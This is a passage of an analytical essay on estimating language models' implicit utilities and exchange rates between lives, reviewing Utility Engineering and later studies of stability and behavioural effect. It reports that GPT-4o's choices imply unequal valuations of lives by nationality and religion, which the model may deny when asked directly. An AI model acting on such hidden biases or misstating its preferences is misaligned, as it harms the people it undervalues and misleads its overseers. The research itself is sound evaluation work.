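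When training a language model, developers similarly have to decide whether to keep a change that makes its answers more helpful but less safe. Unless one value has strict priority, they need at least a rough exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. A fixed reward applies the same rate every time, which avoids losses from repeatedly switching between options.

This is a strong argument for a consistent rule of choice. It does not show that the rule must be a reward, since Nash learning also ends in action, or that the number guiding the action measures what the outcomes are worth. Nor does it justify reducing everything to one number when developers collect their data. They could record how strong people's preferences are and which answers people cannot rank, and combine this information only when the machine has to choose. Suppose each cure could reasonably count for between 0.1 and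 0.3 of saving Ana, and the authority asks about seven cures. The assistant could recommend saving her and report that it counted each cure as 0.1 and would have recommended the cures at 0.3. A reward model that has learned only a final score for each answer cannot provide that information.

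## How language models trade lives against each other

Developers need reward models only during training, and the finished language model contains no written list of what each outcome is worth. Researchers have tried to infer such a list from a model's answers, much as economists infer Ben's utilities from his choices. If they succeeded, then training can produce a single scale for lives without anyone intending it.

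### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, because models sometimes favour an option for its position. A program selected about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value.

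The researchers then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². On this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(0.8), or 79%. The program fits the averages and variances to the observed choices, much as developers fit a reward model.

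To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of people and fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b. Suppose the curve is 0.4 ln(N) − 0.6 for Japan and 0.4 ln(N) − 1.5 for the United States. These figures are invented, and the zero is arbitrary, as on Ben's scale. The exchange rate follows in three steps:

1. Saving one person in Japan has a utility of −0.6, since ln(1) = 0.
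2. Saving N people in the United States is equally good when 0.4 ln(N) − 1.5 = −0.6.
3. Then ln(N) = 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, so N is about 9.5.

The actual rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was similar, at about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The order from most to least valued was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the blogger Arctotherium, puts the rate at roughly 20 American lives for one Nigerian life. GPT-4o's answers also implied a rate of about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

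The exact rates are sensitive to the gap between the two curves because the last step uses an exponential. If the gap were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the rate would fall from 9.5 to 3.5. The rate also changes with the number of people if the curves have different slopes. With a slope of 0.5 for the United States, one Japanese life would equal about six American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives would equal only about 1,500 American lives.

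Even if these curves fit perfectly, they would not be a utilitarian sum. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to 100. Someone who maximised expected utility on this curve would save ten people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving one or 90, although the gamble saves 45.5 people on average.

### What a good fit shows

The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on a test of general knowledge. More capable models gave more consistent answers when the order of the options changed. They also violated transitivity less often, and for the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. As capability increased, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the lottery axioms require.

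Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the method finds patterns in noise by also applying it to a program that answered at random. The fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of this program's choices on pairs not used in the fitting, compared with 92.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's answers therefore follow a pattern that extends to new questions.

However, many patterns of choice would pass this test. Any complete and transitive ranking of 500 outcomes has a utility function, including one that puts a single life above every listed number of cures. The accuracy score also depends only on which option a model chooses more often, not on how much more often. Suppose a model follows one of two rules each time it answers. In 70% of its answers it helps as many people as possible, and in 30% it puts saving lives first and uses the number of cures only to break ties. It then picks either two cures or 100 cures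 over saving Ana's life 70% of the time, and always picks 100 cures over two. A scale with Ana's life at the bottom, two cures above it and 100 cures at the top would predict the more common answer to all three questions. It would not show that in 30% of the answers no number of cures could outweigh her life.

The formula used to estimate a model's preferences can itself produce some apparent findings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits weights for a model's own payoff, the environment and equality. The weights must add up to one, so a higher weight on the environment lowers the maximum weight on equality. Part of any negative relation between these two estimates therefore comes from the formula rather than the model's choices.

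Forced choice can also hide gaps in a model's ranking, as it can in a person's. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the answers at $3,000 as indifference, and they found that averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better. This supports treating such answers as the absence of a preference, but it does not distinguish indifference from a gap in the ranking. By the small improvement argument, an indifferent chooser should take the money once it rises slightly above $3,000. If GPT-4o's answer still depended on the order at $3,100 and $4,000, its ranking would have a gap, and averaging would record it as a tie.

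### Whether the rates hold in other settings

The answers barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them or relabelled the options. In practice, though, a model usually has to make such a choice during another task, such as writing an article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task by telling five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or by giving them no task. They let the models reason briefly before answering. The study collected over 1.2 million choices, about half comparing 50 outcomes and the rest comparing countries on traits such as beauty and democracy.

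The 50 outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across settings. The average rank correlation between two settings was 0.96, where 1 means the same order. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Among the outcomes about human life, which concerned people in seven regions, the correlation averaged 0.88 overall and 0.71 between the two most different settings. About 61% of all outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

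To compare the sizes of the utilities, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest ratio across the five settings by the smallest. The median result was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they compared human lives with $1 million or $100 million, the median was about 1.9.

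A shift by a factor of 2.47 could change the advice to the health authority. If saving Ana counted as much as five cures in one setting, it could count as much as about 12 in another. If the authority had to choose between saving Ana and curing eight patients, an assistant that added up the utilities would recommend the cures in the first setting and saving Ana in the second.

This figure has two limitations. First, dividing by a utility close to zero exaggerates small changes. If one outcome stays at 3 while another rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio falls from 30 to 10. This probably explains some of the most extreme results, such as the tenth of pairs that shifted by a factor of 22 or more, but it affects the median less. Second, the ratio is a different quantity from the earlier rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life, which compares numbers of people and does not depend on where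 zero utility is set. The study therefore does not show how far that rate would move.

Some of the gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates is due to random variation, but that is unlikely to explain all the instability. When one model compared countries, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's answers.

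A defender of stable values could reply that a model writing a Reddit post predicts what such a post would say, just as a novelist can write a character's opinions without sharing them. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they cannot separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers its user expects. But the same doubt applies to the prompt with no task, which led models to write in a formal, essay-like style. There is no special reason to think that answers to that prompt reveal the models' real values.

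### Pricing people's time

Rates that involve money are hard to interpret even when they are stable. In October, *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a given payment for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. The study varied the user's country across 193 states and the offer from $1 to $25, then estimated the payment at which each model switched from no to yes.

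The average payment across models and three wordings of the question was $12.20 for Europe and $7.50 for Africa, with the other continents between $8.70 and $9.30. All five models gave Europe the highest figure. Some models' answers depended heavily on the wording. Mistral Large 3 gave averages between $9 and $18 on the first two wordings but the maximum of $25 for every country on the third.

A single scale could produce both this result and GPT-4o's seemingly opposite ranking of lives, which favoured poorer countries. A lower price may only reflect a lower income, as with the two towns and the air filter. Average income explained over 80% of the variation between countries for two of the models, but much less for the other three. The lower prices could still harm users, since an assistant negotiating for someone in Africa might settle for less.

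### Whether the fitted values guide behaviour

People usually act on their strong preferences, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of choices on new pairs. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They promised the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promise.

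The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice. The table leaves out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced the better text |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
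| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and the models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing made no difference either.

This is strong evidence that a high fitted utility does not work as an incentive for these models, but weaker evidence that the utilities have no influence at all. Training may have taught the models to give every user the same effort, and they may not treat the sponsor's promise as real. Harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the models' work, so they did not ignore the promise entirely. However, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The researchers also did not test the most advanced models.

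Other kinds of behaviour fit the utilities better. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also report that Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that those preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice is what matters for the health authority, because an assistant could put equal effort into every report and still recommend the wrong patients.

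### How to test for a single scale

The best evidence that the fitted values are real comes from the models' internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from this activity. For small models, the formula did little better than chance, but for larger ones it came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices. However, such a formula can rely on information that the model does not use to make decisions. Different large models also had similar utilities, which would be surprising if each model's answers were arbitrary, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data.

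The case against relies on the changes between settings and the lack of an effect on effort. The wording of the original question is another reason for doubt, because news that someone has survived a fatal illness also reveals that the person was ill, and a model may rank the news without deciding whom to save. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts don't specify a background state of the world, so each model assumes its own. For example, a model that already assumes a cure for cancer exists may assign little value to news of one. They add that strict moral prohibitions are hard to express as utilities, a problem that lexical priority also raises.

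The evidence so far better supports a fairly stable broad order than a fixed exchange rate. A stronger test would use the fitted rates to predict decisions in realistic tasks. Researchers could state who lives and who dies under each option, allow the answer "I can't rank these", and estimate how many cures equal a life. They could then ask the same model to divide a hospital budget, write a newspaper editorial and advise a minister, increasing the number of cures in each task until its recommendation changed. If the model has one scale, its recommendation should change at about the predicted number in every task. If it has a separate habit for each kind of task, the number at which it changes should be steady within a task but differ between tasks.

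Researchers could also alter the internal activity that the linear formula uses to estimate the utilities. If the A and B answers and the hospital budget then changed by matching amounts, the model would be using the same values for both. If only the A and B answers changed, the fitted utilities would describe only how the model answers those questions, and the authority could not use them to predict whether the model would recommend saving Ana.
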